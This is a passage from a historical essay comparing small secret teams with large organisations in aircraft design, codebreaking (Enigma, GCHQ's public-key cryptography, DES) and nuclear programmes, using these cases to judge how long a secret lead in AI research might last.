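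Johnson's engineers could correct their own mistakes in an afternoon, but they mostly had to wait for a better engine. The Air Force needed every engine of the version Johnson wanted for Martin's rival aircraft, so the first U-2s flew with a heavier and weaker version. It kept cutting out between 57,000 and 65,000 feet until the better engines arrived in the spring of 1956.

### The same company under different rules

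The evidence so far covers one group that did well under conditions that suited it. Lockheed's other projects are more informative because the way of working differed while the company stayed roughly the same. The four best-known comparisons all come from Johnson's and Rich's memoirs, as quoted by the Good Science Project.

One case is the rescue of the Agena, the rocket stage meant to put the first American spy satellites into orbit. Lockheed's missile division was having great trouble with it. When Johnson arrived to reorganise work on a new version, the Agena-D, he found a reliability figure of 13.6% and 1,206 people in quality control. At one supplier, Lockheed had 40 people inspecting and reporting on an instrument that 35 people were building. Johnson gave responsibility for parts back to the firms that made them and cut quality control to 69 people. The team made 350 drawings instead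 of the projected 3,900, and finished in nine months a job scheduled for 18. Johnson estimated the saving at $50 million or more.

This suggests that the extra people were doing harm, but Johnson changed the manager, the drawings, the suppliers' duties and the inspection system all at once, so nobody can say which change caused the improvement. He also came in when the project was at its worst, and projects in that state often improve whatever anyone does, because engineers have by then found many of the faults. Rich was sensibly cautious about the cause, noting that after 12 failed launches the thirteenth succeeded, "coincidentally or not".

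Before Jack Real ran the Cheyenne programme, which was to build a helicopter for the Army, he and six of his senior supervisors spent six months at the Skunk Works learning Johnson's methods. The programme still grew large. Within another six months, its purchasing department was bigger than Johnson's whole engineering department, which was handling seven projects. Ten Army centres and bases had a say in buying new weapons, and 145 Army staff were working on the programme when it was cancelled. Johnson blamed the Army. But the Cheyenne's rigid rotor was also new and difficult to engineer, and would have been difficult even with a small Army office.

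The JetStar is a cleaner comparison because the Skunk Works handled both versions. It developed the original small jet in eight months with 55 engineers, and six visitors came to inspect the mock-up. Modifying the jet for the Navy took 27 months, and the Navy sent 300 visitors. Rich conceded that the Navy job was a little more complicated, but that would not explain a project more than three times as long, so the customer probably caused much of the delay.

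Rich had to hand the work on Sea Shadow, an experimental stealth ship for the Navy, to Lockheed's struggling and reluctant shipbuilding division. He sent a six-man team under Ugo Coty to protect the stealth design. The division added 85 administrators, and the Navy added about 50 overseers. Lockheed did build the ship, but Rich complained that people who didn't understand radar could overrule those who did. This was a more serious problem than paperwork, because one badly shaped periscope could ruin the ship's stealth.

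In three of the four cases, the main problem was a large and demanding customer. Only in the Agena case did the contractor's own staff shrink while the results improved. The cases are therefore better evidence for small customer offices than for small design teams. They also come from the memoirs of two men who spent their careers defending the method and who chose which stories to tell. Neither was likely to write much about a large, well-staffed Lockheed project that went smoothly, although the company built bombers, fighters and airliners in quantity throughout these years.

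Johnson had another explanation for the lack of imitators. When Northrop tried to hire Rich in the early 1970s to start a Skunk Works, Johnson told him it would never happen. He said executives didn't trust a group whose work they couldn't see, and government contracts paid better when more people worked on them and costs ran over. Even Lockheed's main plant based raises on how many people someone supervised. Rich stayed at Lockheed, and according to the Good Science Project, Northrop's operation turned out much as Johnson had predicted.

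Comparing the Skunk Works with "normal" teams also partly means comparing it with American habits. Dassault in France and Hawker in Britain designed successful fighters with small teams and without Johnson's rules. Some of the gap between the Skunk Works and its American rivals must therefore come from how large the rivals' staffs had grown, rather than from anything peculiar to the Skunk Works.

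### When the same method ran late

The CIA chose Lockheed again in 1959 for the U-2's successor, the A-12, which was to fly at more than three times the speed of sound. Convair's competing design would have been harder to see on radar, but Lockheed's was cheaper, at $96.6 million for 12 aircraft without engines against $121.6 million. Lockheed had also delivered the U-2 on time and under budget, while Convair had overrun on a bomber.

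By October 1961 Lockheed's costs had reached $136 million and were still rising. The CIA cut the order to ten aircraft, for $161.2 million. The price of each had doubled, from about $8 million to $16 million. The first was due in August 1961 but did not fly until April 1962, and then only with substitute engines. The plane was not ready for operations until November 1965.

The team was still small. Johnson's crew numbered 50 in the spring of 1959, and Rich recalled 75 people in the design group for the whole family of aircraft. The difference was that the A-12 could use much less existing technology. Its skin would get too hot for aluminium, so Johnson chose titanium, but up to 80% of the early deliveries were rejected. The metal was so hard that it broke ordinary tools. The aircraft also needed lubricants that nobody had invented. When technicians first filled the fuel tanks, they found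 68 leaks, and no sealant ever stopped the leaking completely. Pratt & Whitney's new engine was overweight, underpowered and late. A design team of any size would have faced most of these problems, and an AI system that could do the work of 75 engineers overnight would still have had to wait for usable titanium.

Some of the trouble was the team's own fault. In 1965, after repeated wiring failures, Johnson moved to the test site to take charge. He wrote in his log that about a third of the problems were due to "bum engineering". He increased supervision in the electrical group by 500% and tightened inspection. This was roughly the opposite of what he had done with the Agena, and it also worked. Perhaps the right amount of supervision depends on what is going wrong. If so, a fixed rule about keeping staff numbers small would be less useful than Johnson believed.

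Two other projects did worse. The CL-400, a hydrogen-fuelled aircraft that the Skunk Works developed for the Air Force under the name Suntan, never flew. Johnson concluded that it could not carry enough hydrogen to go far, and the CIA's scientific advisers rejected the design in 1958. The D-21 was a drone launched from the back of a modified A-12. In 1966 a failed launch destroyed the carrying aircraft and killed one of its crew. The Air Force then launched the drones from bombers and flew four missions over China between 1969 and 1971, but recovered no usable photographs. Popular accounts of the Skunk Works usually cover only the U-2, the SR-71 and the F-117.

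### How long the aircraft stayed ahead

The Soviet Union ended the U-2's flights over its territory by tracking the aircraft and shooting one down, not by building a better one. CIA officials had expected 18 months to two years of safe flights. Soviet radar followed the aircraft almost as soon as the flights began in July 1956, and by August Bissell doubted that it would last six months. But the Soviet Union could not stop the flights for nearly four years, until a missile brought down a U-2 on 1 May 1960.

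The A-12 had a larger technical lead but was less useful. It was fast enough to photograph North Vietnam in 1967 while missiles exploded behind it, but it never flew over the Soviet Union, the job it was built for. Its designers assumed that an aircraft flying so fast and so high would leave marks on a radar screen too faint and brief for the operator to notice. By 1962, before the A-12 had its proper engines, the Soviet Union had a radar with a computer attached that could pick out those marks. After the loss of the U-2, American presidents were in any case unwilling to send aircraft over the country again. The A-12 flew 29 operational missions before the government retired it in 1968 to avoid paying for both it and a similar Air Force fleet.

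Lockheed didn't get to keep the technology to itself either, because the government had paid for it and could decide to share it. In 1963 several of President Kennedy's advisers worried that secret contracts had given the company a $700 million head start on rivals who hoped to build a supersonic airliner. Partly for that reason, President Johnson publicly revealed a version of the aircraft in February 1964, and the government prepared to brief other firms on how it worked.

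## Declassified archives: codebreaking and public-key cryptography

In cryptography, a secret agency and an outsider sometimes find the same mathematical method independently. Once the archives open, the lead can be measured as the time between the two discoveries. The Skunk Works' lead is harder to measure, because no rival built the same aircraft. Early work in cryptography also needs little equipment, which gives small groups a fair chance and may help explain the cryptographic results that researchers obtained with AI in 2026.

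### Three mathematicians and a cipher machine

In July 1928 a German military station began broadcasting messages enciphered by machine. The Polish Cipher Bureau, part of the army's general staff, tried to read them and gave up. But at the end of that year it set up a cryptology course in Poznań for German-speaking students who were finishing mathematics degrees. Marian Rejewski, in *How Polish Mathematicians Deciphered the Enigma*, credits the bureau's chiefs with seeing the use of mathematicians considerably earlier than other countries' cipher bureaus did. In September 1932 the bureau hired Rejewski, Henryk Zygalski and Jerzy Różycki from the course. That autumn it put Rejewski to work on the German machine, the Enigma. He was the only member of the core team for the first few months, and the bureau kept the project secret even from Zygalski and Różycki.

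An Enigma looked like a portable typewriter with 26 small lamps. When the operator pressed a key, current ran through a plugboard that swapped six pairs of letters, then through three wired drums. A fourth drum sent the current back through the other three and the plugboard to light a lamp. The right-hand drum turned one step at every key press, so the same letter came out differently each time. The drums could go in 6 orders and 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 positions, giving 105,456 settings. The Germans thought this was too few and added the plugboard, which multiplied the number by about 100 billion. They believed that even an enemy who had captured a machine could not read the messages without the day's settings.

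### Why the plugboard could be ignored

The weakness was in how operators used the machine. Each message had its own three-letter key, and the operator enciphered the key twice at the start of the message in case of bad reception. The first and fourth letters of every message therefore stood for the same unknown letter, as did the second and fifth, and the third and sixth.

Rejewski (1980), in *An Application of the Theory of Permutations in Breaking the Enigma Cipher*, gives an example in which three messages from one day begin *dmq vbn*, *von puy* and *puc fmq*. Going from first letter to fourth, *d* leads to *v*, *v* to *p*, and *p* to *f*. With 60 to 80 messages, the chains close up into loops that cover the whole alphabet:

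$$(dvpfkxgzyo)\,(eijmunqlht)\,(bc)\,(rw)\,(a)\,(s)$$

There are two loops of ten letters, two of two and two of one.

Now suppose the Germans change the plugboard so that it also swaps *a* and *d*. The first loop then starts with *a* instead of *d*, and one of the single-letter loops becomes *d*. Different letters are in the loops, but the lengths are still 10, 10, 2, 2, 1 and 1. In symbols, let $S$ be the plugboard's swaps, and let $A'$ and $D'$ be what the drums alone do to the first and fourth letters. Going from first letter to fourth gives

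$$(S A' S^{-1})(S D' S^{-1}) = S\,(A'D')\,S^{-1}.$$

The two plugboard terms in the middle cancel, and the outer two only rename letters, so the loop lengths depend on the drums alone. This removes the 100 billion plugboard settings from the search and leaves only 6 × 17,576 = 105,456 cases.

There were few enough settings to list in a card index. The bureau had a simple device made, the cyclometer, which linked two sets of drums and lit up all the lamps in a loop so that someone could count them. The mathematicians spent over a year recording the loop lengths for every setting, on top of their daily work. Afterwards they could look up a day's pattern and find the whole key, including the plugboard connections, in 10 to 15 minutes.

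### What French intelligence supplied

Making such an index required knowing how the drums were wired, and in 1932 the Poles did not know. Rejewski had six equations, one for each of the first six letters of a message, with three unknowns: the plugboard, the right-hand drum, and everything behind that drum. He could write the equations only by guessing that lazy operators chose message keys like *aaa*. Decades later he still didn't know whether anyone could solve them without more data.

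In December 1932 the French cipher bureau sent Warsaw tables of the daily German keys for September and October, including the plugboard settings, which removed one unknown. The Germans changed the order of the drums every quarter, so the two months had different drums on the right, and Rejewski could work out the wiring of both drums by the same method.

Rejewski still needed some luck. The Poles had bought a commercial Enigma, in which the keys were connected to the drums in keyboard order. He assumed that the military machine was wired the same way, and lost so much time over it that the bureau again considered dropping the project. Then he tried alphabetical order, and it worked at once. He thought the British had got stuck on the same problem, because it was the first thing their codebreaker Dillwyn Knox asked about when the two sides met in 1939.

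The Poles might have broken the cipher without the tables that the French supplied, by using another method that needed two days with the same drum setting and different plugboards. With 105,456 possible drum settings, it would have taken about 380 days to have an even chance of one such pair. Rejewski doubted that the bureau's director would have paid several people for that long with no certainty of success, and he called the intelligence material the decisive factor. But the tables were not enough by themselves, since the French had them too and did not break the cipher.

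This contest is harder to judge than the one between the Wrights and Langley. History Hit's *The Codebreakers* (2018) puts the British codebreaking service at 130 people in 1939, but we can't tell from that figure how many of them were working on Enigma. Poland also had more to fear from Germany than Britain or France did, so it may simply have tried harder.

### When the problem became one of quantity

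In a two-week count in early 1938, the bureau deciphered 75% of the Enigma messages its radio stations intercepted. Rejewski thought that a few more staff would have raised this to 90%.

On 15 September 1938 the Germans began having each operator pick a new starting position for every message. A day's messages no longer shared a pattern, so the card index was useless for the armed forces' traffic. Within a week or two the Poles had two replacements. One was a machine they called a bomb, which ran through all 17,576 positions for one drum order in about two hours. A factory under the bureau's control had built six by November, one for each order. The other was Zygalski's set of perforated sheets. The codebreakers stacked the sheets in a prescribed way, and with enough messages a single hole showed through all of them at the right setting.

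On 15 December, the Germans issued two more drums. Operators now chose three from five, which gave 60 possible orders instead of 6. The Poles soon worked out the new wiring, because the Nazi party's security service had adopted the new drums but kept the old procedure. But they lacked labour and equipment. Six bombs would have needed 20 hours to go through 60 orders, and each bomb required 36 pairs of the new drums. The Poles had finished two sets of sheets and needed 58 more. Each set had 26 sheets with about a thousand holes per sheet, so they would have had to cut about 1.5 million more holes. Meanwhile, they could read army messages only when the three original drums were in use, about one time in ten.

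Rejewski described the new drums as "a change in the quantity but not in the quality of our work". A small group has little advantage when only the amount of work grows, because its members may know exactly what to do and still be too few to do it. If AI research mostly needs more experiments and more compute, its situation is closer to that of the Poles in 1939 than to Rejewski's in 1932.

On 25 and 26 July 1939, the Poles showed the British and French everything they had. According to Rejewski, the Poles learned nothing in return, because neither service had got past the first difficulties. The Poles had led their allies by about six and a half years, and because they ended that lead by sharing their work, we can't know how long the British and French would have taken on their own. Germany invaded Poland five weeks later. Rejewski and his colleagues escaped to France and kept working there,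 but of the daily keys that they and the British recovered with the perforated sheets, the British found 83%.

### Ten thousand people at Bletchley Park

Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, Bletchley Park, had nearly 10,000 personnel by 1945. Three quarters of them were women, according to Google Arts & Culture's *The women of Bletchley Park*. BCS's *Bletchley Park* reports that nearly 2,000 members of the women's naval service operated 210 Bombes, the British machines for finding Enigma settings. *Bletchley Park and Big Science* argues that Bletchley was a mechanised enterprise with a considerable budget, contrary to the familiar picture of a college common room.

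German changes to the machine made this growth necessary. By 1939 the German navy had eight drums to choose from, which gave 336 possible orders, and its later four-drum machine had 1,680. I. J. Good, the statistician who wrote about the intelligence explosion, gives these figures in an afterword to Rejewski's article.

New ideas still came from a few people. A second afterword, by the cryptologist Cipher Deavours, explains that Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman designed the Bombes on a different principle from the Polish bombs, one that relied on guessing part of a message. Good describes a minor improvement of his own. Clerks were filling large tables with scores such as 3.7, and he proposed a smaller unit that they could round to a whole number. This saved hours each day they used the method, but it mattered only because dozens of people were doing the arithmetic.

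Colossus, the electronic machine that Bletchley used from February 1944, also began with a small group. It attacked a German teleprinter cipher that the British called Tunny. Rejewski believed that it had been built for Enigma, and both afterwords correct him. His mistake shows that the memories of people who worked in secret can be unreliable, since even the man who first broke Enigma did not know what his allies had done next.

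The mathematician Max Newman drew his engineers from two failed projects to build machines for breaking Enigma. Technics History's *The Electronic Computers, Part 2* (2017) names C. E. Wynn-Williams, who came from a radar laboratory, and William Chandler, Sidney Broadhurst and Tommy Flowers of the Post Office's research station at Dollis Hill. The official history of the attack on Tunny, quoted in *Colossus Origins and Originators*, calls Colossus "entirely the idea of Mr. Flowers". In *The Design of Colossus*, Flowers traced it to his prewar research on telephone faults and to a series of lucky chances.

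But Flowers had a large organisation behind him. The first Colossus had about 1,600 vacuum tubes, and the historian Thomas Haigh, quoted by the IEEE Computer Society, notes that several other engineers contributed to the design and that women did much of the wiring. Managers on both sides supported Flowers, contrary to a popular story that he built the machine at his own expense without the knowledge of Bletchley's managers. Colossus helped to read Tunny, but it was useful only to an organisation that could intercept the messages, translate them and get them to generals in time.

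### Public-key cryptography, discovered twice

After the war the British codebreaking service became GCHQ, the Government Communications Headquarters. By the 1960s the armed forces were struggling to distribute the vast number of secret keys their ciphers needed. It seemed obvious that two people had to share a secret before they could communicate securely.

James Ellis, who worked on the problem at GCHQ, changed his mind after reading a 1944 report from Bell Telephone. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis describes the report's method, in which the person receiving a call adds noise to the line and subtracts it afterwards. An eavesdropper can't subtract it, because only the receiver knows what the noise was. One night in bed, Ellis wondered whether written messages could work the same way, and within minutes he had proved that they could in principle. His proof used lookup tables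 too large for anyone to build, so his secret report of January 1970, *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, showed only that a solution existed in theory.

Clifford Cocks found a practical method of non-secret encryption. He had left a doctorate in number theory and been at GCHQ for about six weeks when his mentor described the problem to him. Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* recounts that he worked out the basis of a method at home that night. He thought it helped that he hadn't realised how many people had already tried. *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) sets out the whole method in about a page.

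It depends on the fact that multiplying two large primes is easy and recovering them from the product is hard. The version now in use is called RSA, and small numbers are enough to show how it works:

1. The receiver picks two primes, 3 and 11, and keeps them secret. Their product is 33.
2. The receiver publishes 33 and an exponent, 3.
3. The receiver also works out a private exponent. The rule is that the two exponents, multiplied together, must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Since 3 × 7 = 21, the private exponent is 7.
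4. To send the number 4, the sender cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31.
5. The receiver raises 31 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4.

The last step is easy to check by hand, because 31 is 2 less than 33 and so behaves like −2:

$$31^{7} \equiv (-2)^{7} = -128 \equiv 4 \pmod{33}.$$

An eavesdropper who sees 33, 3 and 31 needs the private exponent, and finding it requires the number 20, which is calculated from the two primes. Anyone can factor 33 into 3 and 11, but nobody has published a practical way to factor the product of two primes of several hundred digits each on an ordinary computer. Cocks's version was a special case in which the public exponent was the product of the two primes.

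Two months later Malcolm Williamson, a childhood friend of Cocks who also worked at GCHQ, described another method in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, which relied on the difficulty of reversing exponentiation in a finite number system. He later simplified the method so that two people each send the other one number, and both then calculate the same secret key.

The public knew nothing of this work. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman presented the general idea of public-key cryptography at a conference in June 1976, and in November they published *New Directions in Cryptography*, which contained the simplified key exchange. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT wrote up their method, named RSA after their initials, in April 1977. ETHW's *Milestone-Proposal:Invention of Public-key Cryptography* also lists Ralph Merkle among the rediscoverers. He and Hellman published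 a different scheme that year, which Ellis acknowledged GCHQ had not anticipated.

| Discovery | GCHQ document | Open document | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general idea | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| Method based on factoring (RSA) | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Method based on powers | January 1974 | November 1976 | 2 years 10 months |
| Simplified key exchange | August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months |

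The last row probably understates GCHQ's lead, because it dates Williamson's simplified method from when he wrote it down. Ellis remembered that Williamson had the method long before then, but there is no earlier document to prove it.

GCHQ took 46 months to get from the general idea to a method based on factoring, while the academics took 10. The academics had somewhat better computers and more active research in the theory of computation to draw on, but they could also simply show the problem to more people. Ellis could discuss his only with colleagues who had security clearance, several of whom thought it was crazy. Diffie and Hellman made theirs public, and three people they didn't work with solved it.

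### Why GCHQ gained so little

The method was too slow for the computers of the time. In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, Williamson (1976) estimated that a single key exchange would take a minicomputer about five minutes. GCHQ would have needed special hardware, which it decided not to build because the aim had been to save money on distributing keys. Cocks still thinks that was the right decision.

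Williamson had delayed writing his note partly because he had come to doubt the whole theory, having no proof that an enemy couldn't break the method. Publication would have let many more people look for flaws, but GCHQ couldn't publish.

GCHQ also missed some of the uses of public-key cryptography. Diffie and Hellman saw that the same mathematics could produce digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Schneier on Security's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* points out that GCHQ had overlooked this. The agency's customers were soldiers and diplomats, so it had little reason to think about strangers buying things from one another. Cocks has admitted that he did not foresee where the technology would go.

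GCHQ also misjudged how close its rivals were. *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's history published by the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes a classified paper that Ellis wrote in July 1976, after Diffie and Hellman's conference talk. Ellis concluded that they had little idea how to make their scheme work, but a month later they had done it. By 15 October, an NSA official, Andrew Arenth, was recording in a memorandum that the secret was out. Ellis was badly wrong about the size of his lead, even though he understood the subject as well as anyone and had his rivals' paper. A company with a secret method for improving AI would have the same difficulty judging its lead, and would probably have less information about its rivals.

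GCHQ kept its discovery classified until December 1997, the month after Ellis died and more than twenty years after the discovery had stopped giving the agency a lead.

### A secret that lasted sixteen years

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to protect the messages between cash machines and its central computer. The resulting cipher became a US national standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), in 1977. Coppersmith (1994) names ten developers, including himself, in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. By 1974 they knew about a powerful way of attacking ciphers, which academics later named differential cryptanalysis.

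The trick resembles Rejewski's. A cipher like DES mixes the secret key into the message with an operation called XOR, which compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. An attacker who can get messages enciphered chooses two, $a$ and $b$, and looks only at the difference between them. The key $k$ then cancels:

$$(a \oplus k) \oplus (b \oplus k) = a \oplus b.$$

The attacker next works out how that difference is likely to change as it passes through the cipher's lookup tables. Each DES table can produce 16 output differences, so if all were equally likely, a guess would be right one time in 16. In one table, though, a certain input difference leads to the same output difference one time in four. By chaining such guesses through all 16 rounds of the cipher, the attacker can eventually work out parts of the key.

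IBM's team designed DES so that no guess about a working table would succeed more than one time in four, and so that an attacker would have to guess correctly at many tables in a row. After talking to the NSA, the team kept its reasons secret, because disclosing them would have revealed the attack and lost the United States an advantage over other countries. Outsiders wrongly suspected that the tables hid a deliberate weakness, though they had some reason to be suspicious. According to an encyclopedia article reproduced by SolarSPELL, the NSA helped to strengthen the tables while pressing IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two settled on 56.

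The first pieces of differential cryptanalysis appeared publicly in 1988, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, Biham and Shamir then used it to break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. But they later estimated that an attack on the full cipher needed more than 100 trillion messages chosen by the attacker, which made it impractical.

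IBM's lead was therefore about 16 years, nearly five times as long as GCHQ's lead with the factoring method. IBM also got more out of its lead, because it could build the knowledge into a cipher that people could use without knowing why its tables were designed as they were. Both discoveries came from small core teams, so team size can't explain why one lead lasted longer. The difference more likely came from how many outsiders were working on each problem. Anyone planning a computer network would eventually ask how strangers could share a key, but in the 1970s very few people outside governments worked on breaking ciphers. Two cases aren't enough to establish this, but it would also fit the Wrights' experience, since their lead shrank quickly once many others were building aeroplanes.

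### What the archives leave out

Failures leave far fewer records than successes. The first Polish attempt on Enigma left only a few sheets of paper covered in writing. Ellis mentions only that various ideas had flaws when describing the GCHQ attempts between 1970 and 1973. Outsiders can't count the small groups at GCHQ or the NSA that had a clever idea and failed, so they can't calculate a success rate from the archives.

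Some of the successes are also poorly documented. The Poles destroyed most of their files and equipment in September 1939, and much of their story rests on what Rejewski remembered four decades later. His two accounts differ by a day on when the Germans replaced the reflecting drum in 1937. That discrepancy is minor, but there is often no other source to check his memory against.

The measured leads are also likely to be too short. Ellis wrote that agencies normally release a secret only after showing that they have nothing more to gain from keeping it. An agency would still gain from keeping a method that outsiders have never found, so the table would not include a forty-year lead that is still going. The lead in public-key cryptography may itself be understated. *Going to war over prime numbers*, in Times Higher Education, reports a claim by Bobby Inman, a former director of the NSA, that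 his agency had the idea before GCHQ did. If he is right, GCHQ was the first to rediscover the idea, and the real lead was longer than six years and five months.

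## Secret nuclear programmes and the Nth Country Experiment

Experiments avoid the problem of failures missing from archives. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the US government, ran an experiment to test whether a few young physicists could design an atomic bomb from public sources.

### Three physicists and a library

American officials had worried for years about which country would get the bomb next. When only three had it, analysts called this the "4th country" problem. After France became the fourth in 1960, they began to write about an "Nth country", meaning any of an unknown number of future nuclear states. The National Security Archive (2025), which has published the surviving records of the Nth Country Experiment, explains that the physicists had to produce a "credible" design for a weapon powerful enough to affect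 a small nation's foreign relations.

The laboratory picked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates, and expected the work to take a year. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966 for a regular job at the laboratory. They could read anything public and ask for computer calculations, but they had to avoid all contact with secret information. They could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing. Its members knew the right answers, and James Frank, the weapon designer who edited the final report, worried about "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". The team finished its draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work.

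The three had an advantage over the scientists who built the first bomb because they could read twenty years of published physics and knew that a bomb was possible. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime project, testified in 1945 that the "big secret" was simply that the thing went off, as Burr (2003) recounts in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns Over the Ease of Nuclear Proliferation*. Langley's flying models had similarly shown the Wrights that powered flight was possible.

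Frank did not think that just any three physicists could have done it. He placed these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, which is still a large group. The experiment tested only one team, so it can't give a success rate. If only one such team in twenty were capable of the task, Livermore would still have had a 5% chance of picking a capable one.

### Whether the design would have worked

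Nobody built the weapon, so assessments of its quality are only opinions, and government censors have blacked out most of them. The final report included a critique by F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain. In the readable parts, they wrote that the laboratory's own calculations, made with programs the three physicists couldn't use, disagreed with two of the team's figures. They also thought the team was too confident in its prediction of the weapon's explosive power. The physicists had chosen the harder of two known approaches, partly because it was more interesting, and admitted that they could have finished the other much sooner. Eby and Germain questioned this priority, pointing out that a real government might care more about quick results.

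In *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012), the historian Alex Wellerstein found nothing to show that the design was a success, and he thought the experiment should not be cited as proof that bombs are easy to design. In his view, the hard part is having any confidence that a weapon will work as expected, which the United States and the Soviet Union gained from thousands of test explosions. The best evidence that the design would have worked was Dobson's recollection, decades later, that Frank had told the team their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of Hiroshima.

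The documents released in 2025 slightly strengthen the case for success, because they show that the laboratory regarded the experiment as a success at the time. Dobson and Selden toured government agencies to brief officials on it. In his introduction to the briefings, Frank listed only two facts about the experiment that were not secret: the team had used only unclassified sources, and it had succeeded. A State Department notice inviting officials to one briefing also called the design workable.

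However, nearly all of this evidence depends on Frank. He edited the report, introduced the briefings and made the remark that Dobson remembered. The official who wrote the State Department notice had already heard a briefing. Frank was an experienced designer with no obvious reason to flatter three beginners, so his judgement should carry some weight. The design would probably have exploded, but outsiders can't tell how powerfully.

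### What a design on paper leaves out

The three physicists assumed that the Nth country already had a laboratory and factories that could make five to ten weapons a year. An appendix to their report put the cost of the plant for the nuclear material at about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run it, including pay for several hundred people. If it employed 300 people, the plant would use as much labour in two and a half working days as the whole design took.

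The experiment also did not test the three physicists' practical skill, because they never had to make anything. Frank doubted that even stolen blueprints would give another country much understanding of how to make a bomb. The National Security Archive relates this to what sociologists call tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by doing a job alongside others who can already do it.

### Where the Manhattan Project's money went

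The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, shows how much work comes after the design. In *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), Wellerstein breaks down its spending to the end of 1945:

| Part of the project | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mainly production plants) | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington (production plant) | $390 million | 21% |
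| Raw materials | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (weapon design) | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Government overhead and backup plants | $64 million | 3% |

Los Alamos and the other research took less than 8% of the Manhattan Project's money. If a team of geniuses had done all that research at no cost, the project would still have cost over $1.7 billion. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb."

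But better knowledge could have cut construction costs as well as research costs. Three plants at Oak Ridge enriched uranium by different methods, and the Manhattan Project built other plants only as a backup. If its leaders had known from the start which method was best, they could have built less. Research can therefore make production cheaper, even where it can't replace production.

Los Alamos and its associated sites had a couple of thousand employees at most when the project's workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, according to Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). Many more people worked on the project in total, because workers who quit or lost their jobs had to be replaced. About 20% of workers at the Hanford construction site left every month. Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people, or one American in 250, had worked on the bomb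 by August 1945, though his estimate assumes a steady rate of turnover and may count some people twice. In its most expensive year, the project accounted for 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of GDP, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009).

Few of these people belonged to the core team, because most did not know what they were making. Many found out from the radio after the bombing of Hiroshima, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme. Wellerstein suggests that the scientists became so much more famous than the factories partly because the official account published after the war was mostly about physics, which was the easiest part to declassify. The account left out the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering, so anyone relying on it would have overestimated how much a few clever people had done.

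### Two refugees and a memorandum

A few people did matter a great deal at the beginning, though. In early 1940 most physicists who had considered an atomic bomb either doubted that it was practical or hoped that it wasn't. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees from Nazi Germany working at the University of Birmingham, argued in a few typed pages that one could be built. They set out what a bomb would require, what it would do to a city and the people in it, and why a factory could supply the material. According to Xconomy's *Milestones of Innovation 4* (2015), British rules barred them from war work because they were citizens of an enemy country.

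The memorandum reached Henry Tizard, a senior scientific adviser to the British government, on 19 March 1940. He had a committee set up to test its claims. The committee began meeting in April and funded research at four universities. At first it excluded Frisch and Peierls from the work they had started, and admitted them as consultants only after they protested.

The committee also sent its minutes to its American counterpart, whose chairman locked them in his safe. The Americans did not take the idea seriously until the summer and autumn of 1941. On 9 October Vannevar Bush, who ran US war research, took the British findings to President Roosevelt. Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible on research but to come back before starting production, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. Xconomy goes further and describes the result as a decision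 for an all-out programme. Roosevelt approved the next report in writing in January 1942, after the United States had entered the war.

Within weeks, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who had no official standing, changed what the British government thought possible. Within about nineteen months, they had also changed what the American government thought possible. Their argument didn't require a laboratory the size of Los Alamos, but they needed Tizard to read the memorandum and a committee with money to check it. Britain took the idea seriously first but did not build the wartime bomb. It merged its effort into the Manhattan Project, and many of its scientists went to work in the United States.

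### Three countries that tried with less

Germany had an even earlier start. The Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms could split. But the German wartime programme had fewer than a thousand scientists and a budget of 8 million reichsmarks, according to DW's *Why didn't the Nazis beat Oppenheimer to the nuclear bomb?*. In today's money that is about $24 million, or a thousandth of what the Manhattan Project cost. Hitler had trouble understanding the project, and it lost its political support in 1942.

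Some of the German scientists later said they had opposed the bomb on moral grounds and held the work back. They had an obvious motive for saying so after losing the war, and sabotage isn't needed to explain the failure. Wellerstein thinks their scientific understanding, though wrong in places, was not far behind. The difference was that Germany never began turning laboratory work into an industrial programme, and even a perfect theory would not have given it the factories it needed.

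South Africa is the best evidence that a much smaller programme can succeed. In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk revealed that the country had planned seven nuclear devices, completed six and then dismantled them (*Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*). About 70 people worked on the programme in the early 1980s and about 230 in 1989, half of them directly on the weapons. *Proliferation Risk Assessment of Former Nuclear Explosives/Weapons Program Personnel* (2007), a University of Pretoria study, estimates that about 400 people worked on it in total. Waldo Stumpf, the head of the state Atomic Energy Corporation, said in a conference talk that the programme cost under 680 million rand, or about $200 million (Stumpf, 1995). Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the American cost at $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars, so South Africa spent about 1%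 as much.

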